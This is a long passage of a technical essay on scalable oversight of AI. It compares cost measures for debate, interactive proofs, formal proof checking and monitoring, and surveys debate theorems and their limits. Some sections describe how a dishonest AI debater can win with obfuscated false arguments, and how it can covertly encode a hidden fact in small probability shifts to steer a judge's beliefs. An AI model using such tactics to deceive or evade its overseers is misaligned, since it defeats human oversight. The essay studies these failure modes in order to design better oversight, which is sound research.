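# Which Cost Measure Should Decide Whether an Oversight Scheme Scales

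## What it means for checking to cost less than doing

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check in full. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which uses the example of a robot that cleans offices. A user could judge the robot's work well by inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every trial the robot learns from, so its trainers rely on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defined the problem by ability instead of time, as how to supervise a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

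Most proposed solutions rest on the hope that evaluating work is easier than producing it, an idea Leike (2024) described in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI. "Easier" could mean fewer steps, less waiting, less labour or less money, and a check can be easier in one of these ways and harder in another.

Checks need to be cheap mostly because there are so many actions to check. Even if people with AI assistance could determine whether any single action was acceptable, doing so for every action would cost too much, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) argued that this is the central case. People would eventually understand most of what an AI system did if they investigated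 for long enough, but a project has to set a budget for each action, which will be a small fraction of the total. Office workers have the same problem on a smaller scale. An executive assistant quoted in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) uses AI to draft itineraries and briefings, and now sets aside time to check them for errors.

### Four ways of checking

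The prover is the AI system or person that does the work and argues that it is correct, and the verifier is whoever or whatever checks it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two AI provers answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Each prover wins by exposing flaws in the other's argument, so the judge follows a single line of argument instead of reading every possible one. The scheme depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

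Interactive proofs come from theoretical computer science and need only one prover, whom the verifier does not trust. The verifier asks randomly chosen questions about the computation, and each answer restricts what the prover can consistently say next. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) compares this to a lawyer questioning a witness. The classical versions require a task with an exact mathematical definition. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends interactive proofs to some tasks that involve oracle queries, which are requests for answers that nobody can compute within the protocol, such as human judgments.

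Machine proof checking works when the prover can write its argument in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that every step follows from the rules. Anthropic reported that its model Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, to write a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People can trust such a proof without following it, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one.

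Monitoring is the least formal of the four. A verifier, often a cheaper AI model, reads what an AI system does as it works and flags suspicious actions for a person to review or a program to block. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* places monitoring between audits before a system's release and investigations after an incident.

### Five measures of cost

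Asymptotic complexity describes how fast the work a task requires grows as the task gets larger. It is usually written in big-O notation, where the work for a task of size m is O(m²) if, for large m, it stays below some fixed multiple of m². Suppose a prover multiplies two m-by-m matrices (tables of numbers) and gives a verifier the product. Computing it by the schoolbook method takes about m³ steps. The verifier can check it with a method by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, which multiplies a random column of zeros and ones by the two original matrices in turn, multiplies the same column by the claimed product, and compares the results. This takes about 3m² steps and misses a wrong product at most half the time. Twenty independent rounds take about 60m² steps and reduce the miss rate, the probability that wrong work passes, to below one in a million.

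For m-by-m tables, checking takes O(m²) steps and doing takes O(m³), so checking takes fewer steps when the tables are large enough. The break-even size is m = 60, which big-O notation doesn't show because it drops constant factors. For 50-by-50 tables, doing takes 125,000 steps and checking takes 150,000.

Operation counts include constant factors. They give the number of basic steps, such as multiplications, pages read or oracle queries, at a particular problem size, but not how long each step takes or what it costs. A method that uses fewer steps can therefore still take longer or cost more. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) ran a protocol on computations that consult an oracle between 256 and about 67 million times. Their verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries, far fewer than direct evaluation needs at any of these sizes. But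 even without the one-time preparation, the verifier ran faster than direct evaluation only for computations of about seven million queries or more. The oracle was a small image classifier, which takes very little time to answer. The saving in queries would have mattered much more if a person had been answering them.

Wall-clock time runs from when the work arrives to when the verdict is delivered. It includes time spent in a queue but not how many people or machines were busy. Shlegeris separated two problems that both look like slowness. High latency means that each verdict arrives late, so an AI agent waiting for permission sits idle. Low throughput means that the overseer's budget does not buy enough verdicts in a given period. Hiring a second reviewer doubles throughput but may not reduce latency.

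Human-hours are the total working time of everyone involved. They leave out machines and waiting, and they count a specialist's hour the same as a beginner's. They also leave out how tiring the work is, which is much of the complaint in the Kansas Press Association piece, whose author counts mental energy as well as time among the costs of verification.

Measuring cost in dollars puts labour, computing and delay on one scale by multiplying each by its price. This leaves out anything that has no price, and a price can mislead when the quantity changes a lot. A firm that pays $600 for an hour of a specialist's time cannot assume that it can buy ten thousand hours at that rate.

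### Two claims that sound alike

Write D for the doing cost, what the overseer would spend to do the task without the scheme. Write V for the checking cost, what the verifier spends on one piece of work. "Checking is cheaper than doing" is then the claim that

V < D.

Two more costs stand outside this comparison. Prover overhead, P, is what the prover spends, beyond doing the task, to make the work checkable: the extra rounds of a debate, or the labour of turning an argument into Lean. Set-up cost, S, is what somebody spends once, for instance on writing a specification, and shares over all N pieces of work that the scheme goes on to check. "The scheme pays" is the claim that

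S/N + P + V < D.

This can fail by a wide margin even when V is well below D. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) found in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* that the literature on checking outsourced computation had tended to conflate the two claims. Papers that computed break-even points generally ignored the prover's costs, and the analysis of an earlier system included those costs but left out set-up. When verification, proving and set-up were all counted, their own system, which uses custom chips, broke even on operating costs at about 30 parallel copies of a computation.

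The left side still omits the ordinary cost of having an AI do the task, because P covers only the prover's extra work. Where that cost is large, an overseer deciding whether to delegate at all should add it.

D also has to be defined carefully, because it depends on what the overseer would otherwise have done. Walfish and Blumberg timed several proof systems on the multiplication of 128-by-128 matrices. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic took 3.5 milliseconds, which was faster than every verifier. A slower library that keeps full precision took 103 milliseconds, and several verifiers were faster than that, excluding set-up time. Sometimes the overseer cannot do the task with any amount of resources. V < D is then automatically true, and the remaining question is whether the overseer has enough resources for V.

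Neither claim means anything without a miss rate. A verifier that approves everything has a V of zero, which is lower than any D, but it misses every error. Cheap AI verifiers have a milder form of this problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that they will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they watch. A verifier that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero, so theorists also fix completeness, the probability that correct work passes.

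### A contract review, with invented numbers

Legal contracts are a common example in this literature. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that every passage of a contract can matter, and that paying an expert to read a whole contract to produce a single training example for an AI system would be prohibitively expensive.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a 200-page contract contains anything that would hurt it. Every figure from here to the end of the table is invented. Without a scheme, an associate at $150 an hour reads all 200 pages in 20 working hours, from Monday at nine to Wednesday at one. With the scheme, an AI reviews the contract, a second AI attacks the review, and the two reread the text 30 times as they argue. Three days later, a senior partner at $600 an hour spends two hours on the ten pages still in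 dispute. Each page a model reads costs one cent. Setting up the scheme takes a month and requires 200 hours of lawyers' time at $400 an hour, plus trial debates on twenty old contracts of the same length. The company expects to review 40 contracts, and the associate and the scheme each miss a serious flaw one time in twenty.

| Measure | D | V | P | S | S/N + P + V | Is checking cheaper than doing? | Does the scheme pay? |
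|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic growth of page readings, for n pages | O(n) | O(1) | O(n) | O(n) | O(n) | yes | undecided |
| Operations (page readings) | 200 | 10 | 6,000 | 120,000 | 9,010 | yes | no |
| Wall-clock hours | 52 | 74 | 1 | 720 | 93 | no | no |
| Human-hours | 20 | 2 | 0 | 200 | 7 | yes | yes |
| Dollars | 3,000 | 1,200 | 60 | 81,200 | 3,290 | yes | no |

The company's head of legal, short of associates, would adopt this scheme, and its head of finance would not. Their disagreement is partly about N. In human-hours the scheme pays from the twelfth contract on, and in dollars from the forty-seventh, so a company that expected 60 contracts would see both of them agree. The salesperson waiting for a signature objects for a different reason, the partner's queue. If the partner answered at once, V would fall from 74 hours to 2 and the scheme would win on the clock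 as well. (Spreading S over N is a little artificial for elapsed time, since the first contract waits the whole month and the fortieth does not wait for the set-up at all.)

Big-O notation cannot show whether the scheme is worthwhile, because the scheme's page readings and the associate's both grow in proportion to the number of pages. The row below the big-O row shows that the scheme uses about 45 times as many page readings as the associate. Whether that matters depends on who does the reading, and it hardly matters if a model reads at a cent a page.

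The comparison between D and V depends heavily on holding the miss rates equal. If the company could accept missing one flaw in five, the partner might look at fewer pages, but the associate could also skim, so D would shrink along with V.

### What "scales" can mean

The table describes a fixed number of contracts, all of one length. People who say that an oversight scheme scales are talking about what happens when something grows, but they don't all mean the same something.

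Sometimes they mean that V/D falls as tasks get larger, which is the sense closest to complexity theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which the number of human judgments stays the same however long the contract is. If the partner's ten pages stayed at ten for a 2,000-page contract, V/D in human-hours would drop from a tenth to a hundredth.

Others mean that V stays within a fixed budget per task. Amodei and colleagues wrote of making better use of a limited oversight budget, and Shlegeris's budget per action is the same idea. A falling ratio of checking to doing does not guarantee that V stays within budget. If checking hours grew as the square root of doing hours, a 10,000-hour task would need a 100-hour check, which is only one percent of the work but far too much for an overseer with ten hours. An overseer can also easily stay within a budget by letting the miss rate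 rise. Reading ten random pages takes the same time whatever the length of the contract, but those pages are less likely to include the bad clause if the contract is longer.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses "scaling" in yet another sense, to describe how the probability of successful oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. In this report's terms, that is a change in the miss rate, without regard to cost.

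The remaining sense is that total oversight has to keep up as the number of tasks grows, so N times V must stay within what the verifiers can supply. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argued that the amount of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece is beyond expert understanding. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model on the same mismatch, in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. Keeping V constant doesn't prevent this. A partner with 30 free hours a week can judge 15 contracts at two hours each, so if AI systems produce 100 contracts a week, 85 go unjudged, however few pages of each are in dispute.

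## The case for asymptotic complexity, and what debate theorems show

A comparison in dollars or seconds goes out of date when prices or hardware change, but a comparison of growth rates doesn't. If doing a task of size n takes a number of steps proportional to n, and checking it takes a number proportional to log n, then checking takes less money and time for every large enough task, whatever the price and duration of a step, provided that neither increases with n.

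A gap that wide also makes constant factors less important. Suppose that doing a task takes n steps and checking it takes 1,000 × log₂ n. Checking takes fewer steps than doing once n exceeds about 13,700. If checking took a thousand times as many steps, that threshold would rise to about 24.5 million, which is only about eleven doublings.

It is hard to test an oversight scheme experimentally on the tasks that matter most, because researchers need to know the right answers to score it. They therefore mostly test it on tasks that people can already check. A theorem can cover tasks of every size and every strategy open to a dishonest AI, including strategies that no current model has learned. A lower bound can also rule out better schemes that nobody has thought of yet.

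The longest line of such theorems in AI oversight concerns debate. Theorists count up to three costs: the judge's time, the number of human judgments, and the time of the two provers, or debaters. The first theorem included only the judge's time, and much of the later work aims to make the assumptions about debaters more realistic.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps stays below some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI can also give it evidence, it can answer the questions in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. In a debate, a second AI, Bob, can reply to the first, Alice. Alice wins a two-turn debate if she can make a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies, and each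 further turn adds another layer of the same kind. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can answer the questions in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

One of their examples is counting the primes below 2⁶⁰. Testing every number would take about 10¹⁸ tests. In the debate, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two half counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half the same way, and so on. After 60 rounds and 60 subtractions, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

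This theorem measures only the judge's time. Bob must be able to count the primes himself to know which half is wrong, and the theorem assumes that both debaters can compute anything. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption about debaters turned out to matter. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, with human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no fix, and they thought the problem might be an important quantitative limitation of debate.

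The standard illustration uses prime numbers again. Alice claims that a very large number x is prime, when it is really the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. To know which one, he would have to factor x, and the RSA cryptosystem is secure only if nobody can do that efficiently. So he guesses, and Alice divides the chosen interval again. After a few rounds she is almost certainly defending a true claim, so she wins the debate even though both debaters know that her original claim is false.

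The judge does very little work throughout. But refuting Alice takes far more computing than she spent misleading the judge, so the prover overhead, P, has become infeasibly large. A theorem about the judge's time alone leaves this out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. For a computation of T steps, honest debaters then need time proportional to T log T, and an honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When human judgments are consistent, the judge needs a fixed number of them however large T is, and time proportional to l log T, where l is the length of one question put to a person. The theorem covers all three costs, but it assumes that a full, humanly checkable transcript exists and that the debaters can predict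 human judgments very accurately. Some AI work may have no such transcript. A programmer, for example, would have to document every piece of code fully enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, lets Alice keep the shorter argument and makes Bob's job easier. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025), Bob states how probable each of Alice's subclaims is, so he no longer has to find the false one. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is off and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. She earns a reward in proportion to his error, but only if she has the direction right. In the last round, a human judges how far off Bob was.

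In the example with ten intervals, Bob can give each claim a one-in-ten chance of being false. Alice cannot find the factors either, so she cannot show that any of his probabilities is badly wrong, and she earns almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her earnings near zero on average and requires not much more computation than hers.

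The answer is partial, because an honest Alice now needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. When two-thirds of a large body of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it is stable with ρ = 4. A chain of q steps that must all be right has ρ = q, so a long proof is about as unstable as an argument can be. Alice can lose with a correct argument if she has no stable version of it. The protection against false arguments does not depend on stability, so the protocol can reject correct work, but its miss rate does not rise.

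Some of the remaining weaknesses are easy to overlook in big-O notation. The bound on Bob's size contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. Theorists treat q as a constant, but with ten subclaims the factor is already about a billion. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody can run, since each step of it needs the true answers, so the theorem establishes that a good Bob exists and leaves it to training to find him. The guarantee is also an average over many questions and does not cover each one. (The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem, which came from the way it defined stability. Three researchers who are now among the authors found it and repaired it.)

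### Reading 43 bits of a trillion

None of these papers examined how little of a debate a judge needs to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues took up that question in *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), defining debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to decide a yes-or-no question correctly. The central proof uses cross-examination, a technique that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) and traced to a conversation with Chelsea Voss.

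Alice and Bob debate a yes-or-no question that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of gates that each combine two bits into one, and its final gate outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. Everyone knows the wiring. Alice argues that the answer is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob points to one gate whose value, he says, does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, he points to that.
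3. The judge reads Bob's pointer. Picking out one gate among s takes log₂ s bits.
4. The judge reads the value that Alice gave for this gate and the values of its two inputs, which is three more bits, and looks up what kind of gate it is. Bob wins if the value is wrong, or if he has pointed to a final gate marked 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the true answer is 0, an honest Alice writes the correct value for every gate, and Bob has no error to point to. If the true answer is 1, Alice must write 0 for the final gate to have any chance of winning. A table in which every gate's value followed from its inputs would end in 1, so at least one value in her table doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob can find it by evaluating the circuit himself.

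The judge therefore reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits. For a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, Alice's transcript is about 10¹² bits long, and the judge reads at most 43 of them. Doubling the circuit raises that limit by one bit. The debate doesn't reduce the debaters' work, since Alice evaluates about a trillion gates and Bob has to do the same to be sure of finding an error.

The same trick works on the judge's algorithm. In the 2018 version of debate, the judge ends by running a polynomial-time algorithm that might have to read the entire transcript. Alice can write out every step of that algorithm too, and Bob can point to a mistake in it, so the judge only has to read a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is now the length of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems a judge can decide by reading that few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with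 one fixed hint allowed for each input length.

No judge can manage with far fewer bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If every one of the n input bits can affect the answer, those positions must include all n, so ℓ must be greater than log₂ n. Letting the judge choose at random and err up to a third of the time saves at most three bits. For an input of a million bits, a judge who may not err needs at least 20 bits, and 63 are always enough if the circuit has n³ gates. Raising the lower bound would be hard, because proving that an efficiently solvable problem needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that it requires a circuit of at least 8n gates. The best circuit bound of that kind at the time was about 5n.

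These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a circuit that all parties can inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited, or when the question depends on human values, which no circuit computes.

### The best possible protocol for a given argument

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, returned in October to debaters with limited power. Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers on the subject support it, 66 out of 99. Bob doesn't have to check all 66, because if her conclusion is false, at least 17 of them don't support it, and checking one at random will expose a false claim about one time in four. If she had said 50 out of 99, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob object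 that an argument is too sensitive in this way, and if he is right, Alice loses immediately.

The sensitivity measure, also written ρ, is equivalent to the stability condition of prover-estimator debate. Each subclaim gets a nonnegative weight, so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would flip the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. It is about 4 for the 66-paper claim and exactly 50 for the 50-paper claim. Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so if Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. Alice then has to defend that subclaim with further subclaims. After d levels, a person judges the one remaining claim, and a false answer at the top is caught with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

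With 99 subclaims at each level, three levels and ρ = 4, the full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom. One run of the debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64. Repeating it 293 times, with one human judgment each time, raises that probability to 99 percent. Li and colleagues also proved that when every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least 4, any checker that is right 99 percent of the time and can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts needs at least 63 judgments. A protocol could need fewer only under some further assumption about how people judge.

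The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which makes training harder.

Li and colleagues pointed out that doubly-efficient debate could settle the same argument with one human judgment instead of 293, but its debaters would have to work through all 970,299 claims. Needing only one human judgment doesn't contradict the lower bound, which counts the judgments Bob has to predict as well as those the judge asks for. A company short of experts would prefer doubly-efficient debate, and one short of computing power would prefer the newer protocol. Asymptotic analysis accurately describes how each cost grows, but not how much of one to trade for the other.

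### From bits to people

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that their theorem gives strong theoretical support to debate as a practical method of oversight, because a person has to examine only a few places in the transcript. This follows if each place is quick to examine. Of the 43 bits, 40 are an address that a computer can look up on its own. The other three are the values at one gate, and checking them takes no understanding. In a debate over a contract, the corresponding step might be deciding whether an indemnity clause conflicts with a definition 80 pages earlier, which may take a lawyer an hour even though the answer is one bit.

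The theorem on doubly-efficient debate is better in this respect, because the judge's time includes l, the length of the question. But l stays constant as the task grows only if each question remains self-contained. If a disputed clause in a 2,000-page contract requires more background reading than one in a 200-page contract, human effort rises with the size of the task even though the number of judgments stays the same.

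The constants can also be enormous. Because people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave a second version of their protocol in which each human judgment is partly random. In their example, an AI reviews studies on caffeine and learning. Alice might say that three-quarters of human raters would find a serious flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters and compares their answers with her figure. The comparison has to be precise, because small errors at many steps could add up to a wrong conclusion. If K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to such errors, the judge needs on the order of K² answers, regardless of the length of the computation.

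Big-O notation counts the number of human answers as constant when K is fixed. The published protocol sets that number at 192d² log 100, with d equal to 150K. For K = 1, using natural logarithms, this is about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. Nobody would collect that many, and a task that needed fewer than 20 million human judgments without the protocol would gain nothing from using it. Even with that many answers, the theorem guarantees only that the honest debater wins at least three times in five. Taking the majority result of about 130 debates would reduce the error to one percent.

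Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving that a constant exists and had no reason to make it small, so it would be unfair to read the 20 million as a forecast. Their computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust over the ones in the text. But knowing only that a constant exists doesn't help someone decide whether to use debate on a task that takes a thousand judgments. The size of the constants also matters for interactive proofs with a single prover, and engineers have measured them there.

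### What a debater can do while telling the truth

The theorems are about whether the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, asked what else a debater could pursue while still winning honestly. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. A debater who also wants the judge to blame the maintenance crew can choose true evidence of danger that also points to neglect. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also comes to believe that the crew was at fault, which nobody examined in the debate.

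In the version of doubly-efficient debate with random judgments, Alice reports a probability in every round, and the rules have to tolerate small errors. With K = 1, she can shift each report by up to about 1/2,400 and still win almost as often as if she had reported her best estimates. If she shifts them all upward when some hidden fact is true and downward when it is false, the transcript carries information about that fact. The amount grows with the number of rounds, up to a limit set by how uncertain the fact was to begin with. At shifts this small, reaching that limit would take millions of rounds. But debate is meant for long computations, which have both the largest asymptotic savings and the most leakage.

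Holland and colleagues proposed letting Bob object to a steady drift over a window of recent rounds, even when no single report is far enough off to challenge. A window of 100 rounds would catch drifts about ten times smaller than a window of one would, but even smaller drifts would still get through. The judge would also have to audit the whole window instead of one report, so the amount of checking rises with the window's length. Their result is consistent with the earlier theorems, but the small amount of checking those theorems require guarantees only a correct verdict and doesn't control what else the judge comes to believe.

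### Wentworth's objection

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to the premise that all of this work shares, that checking is easier than doing. People who believe this tend to think of problems such as solving equations or guessing passwords. These belong to NP, which theorists define as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In his view, the intuition amounts to saying that checking is easier than generating wherever checking is easy.

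His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

Debate reaches well beyond NP, which weakens the objection a little. A program limited to s bits of memory has at most 2ˢ states, so it either halts within 2ˢ steps or repeats itself forever. Two unlimited debaters could settle whether it halts by halving the run about s times, as with the primes, and the judge would check a single step. If the program's memory is unlimited, debate fails too.

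Another reply is that the counterexample compares two different jobs. The writer may choose any program, while the checker has to deal with whatever arrives. Someone who delegates a task can refuse a program that is hard to follow and ask for one that obviously halts. Formally, if the overseer may choose what counts as a proof, checking never has to be harder than generating, because the overseer can accept an empty proof and run the generating algorithm itself. V therefore need never exceed D. This guarantee is weak, since a V equal to D saves the overseer no work. How often V is much smaller than D remains an open question.

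Wentworth answers that refusing obscure work does not protect against an adversary, who will submit a program that only looks simple. He argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error. Writing secure software is easier than establishing that someone else's software has no holes. The usual response is to have a second AI search for holes, since finding a hole is hard but confirming one is usually easy. Debate is based on this idea, but it fails in the case that Barnes and Christiano found, where no debater can locate the flaw. Stable arguments avoid that failure, but nobody knows what share of real work has them.

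Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, applies the argument to everyday purchases. He expects that most of the objects in his house have flaws that he never noticed and would have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects that safety research will turn out badly for the same reason if people delegate it to AI systems. In another example, 100 workers each build one part of a product that works only if every part does. When the product fails, even a worker who tried hard cannot tell whether his own part was at fault.

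Several commenters objected that Wentworth's essay attacked the claim that checking is easy, when their claim was that checking is easier than generating. On their view, a refrigerator's hidden flaws count against delegation only if building a better refrigerator would take less effort than noticing them. Wentworth replied that one property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they cannot easily check it. He named strategic deception and whether a system builds another AI as candidates. Others answered that an overseer can choose to delegate the tasks that are easier to check, and can use the simple deceptions it catches to estimate how likely subtle ones are.

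I find the most damaging point for asymptotic analysis in a side remark by another commenter.

Choosing the best refrigerator lies outside NP because nobody can write down what would count as the right answer, not because it needs too much computing power. The problem therefore has no size n and no growth rate to compare. Debate theorists handle such questions by treating human judgment as an oracle whose answers are correct by definition. A debate can then reduce a large question to one small enough for a person to answer, and the theorems bound the resources this takes. That bound holds even if people cannot recognise a good answer to the small question, but the verdict may then be wrong.

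## The case for counting operations, and what interactive proofs cost

An overseer deciding whether to adopt a scheme has tasks of a particular size. The overseer can't tell from growth rates alone whether those tasks are above the break-even size, but can tell from an operation count, because it keeps the constant factors. An operation count also depends less on circumstances than a running time or a price does. A protocol that needs 76 human judgments today will still need 76 next year, even if computers and wages change. A count can also list different kinds of steps separately, so a reader for whom arithmetic is almost free but human judgments are expensive can weight them accordingly.

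### Checking a matrix product

Freivalds' check for matrix multiplication is simple enough that we can count its operations by hand. Suppose a prover multiplies two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, A and B, and reports the product C. By the schoolbook method, each of C's 10⁸ entries takes 10,000 multiplications and nearly as many additions, so computing C takes about 2 × 10¹² operations.

In each round of the check, the verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. Multiplying a table by a column takes about 2 × 10⁸ operations, and each round does this three times. Twenty rounds therefore take about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations, 167 times fewer than multiplying A by B.

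If C has a wrong entry in row i and column j, the difference between the two columns in position i is the sum of the errors in row i, each multiplied by the matching digit of r. With the other digits fixed, changing the j-th digit from 0 to 1 changes this sum by the error in the wrong entry, so the sum cannot be zero both times. One round therefore misses the error with probability at most one half, and twenty rounds all miss it with probability at most 2⁻²⁰.

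The verifier can draw each number in r from 2²⁰ possible values instead of two. At most one of those values can make the sum zero, so one round achieves the miss rate that previously took twenty rounds. The check now takes 6 × 10⁸ operations, on somewhat longer numbers, and the break-even size falls from 60 rows to 3. Both versions take O(n²) operations, so big-O notation does not show the difference.

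### The exponent falls to 9/4

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, describes how fast the number of operations must grow with the size of the matrices under the best possible method. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the lower limit of the powers ρ for which O(n^ρ) operations are enough to multiply two n-by-n matrices. The schoolbook method gives an exponent of 3. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices gives an exponent of about 2.81.

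The exponent depends only on the number of multiplications. "The additions sort of disappear," as the computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (2021). An operation count also includes the additions. Strassen's original method needs 18 additions where the schoolbook method needs four, so using it once reduces the total number of operations only for tables with at least 16 rows.

Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts how quickly the known bounds on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, changed in the second half of 2026. Google DeepMind lowered the upper bound to about 2.37117 in August, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. On November 24 OpenAI proved that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) recalled that colleagues had often been extremely confident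 that ω was 2. The value surprised him, but he was more surprised that an AI could prove any lower bound above 2.

For n = 10,000, n³ is 10,000 times n², while n^2.25 is 10 times n². Someone who ignored constants would conclude that the checker's advantage at this size had shrunk from 10,000-fold to 10-fold.

Once constants are counted, the answer depends on which version of the check the verifier uses. A method that took exactly n^2.25 operations would multiply the two tables in 10⁹ operations, a twelfth of what the twenty-round check takes. That check would take fewer operations than the multiplication only above 120⁴, or about 207 million, rows. With the one-round check, the break-even size would be 6⁴, or 1,296 rows. Reducing the checker's constant by a factor of 20 reduces the break-even size by a factor of 160,000 because the powers 2.25 and 2 are so close. Constants matter most when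 two growth rates are nearly equal, and a purely asymptotic comparison is least informative in those cases.

No such method exists for tables of a size anyone will multiply. OpenAI's October proof did not construct an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) quotes it as offering "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass (2026) constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. His method begins with a trick that gets c + 2 products of polynomials out of c multiplications but makes the polynomials slightly longer. The exponent approaches 9/4 only as c grows without limit, but the gain from each use of the trick, a factor of 1 + 2/c, shrinks as c grows. The method therefore has to combine a great many uses before it has a saving worth repeating. The result is a recipe for multiplying tables with a fixed number of rows, v, and anyone with a smaller table must pad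 it with zeros up to that size. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", the usual term for a method whose constants rule out any practical use.

The lower bound can be applied at specific sizes because, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, it comes with an explicit constant. For any n of at least 2, multiplying two n-by-n tables takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000 that is 5 × 10⁸, while the one-round check uses 3 × 10⁸ multiplications. At this size, checking the product therefore takes fewer multiplications and divisions than any method of computing it, including methods nobody has discovered. The earlier lower bound that Maier cites, 2.5n², was too low to establish this. Proofs that V is below D at a specific size are rare, and this one needed both a theorem about growth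 and a count of the constants.

### Why one prover is not enough in general

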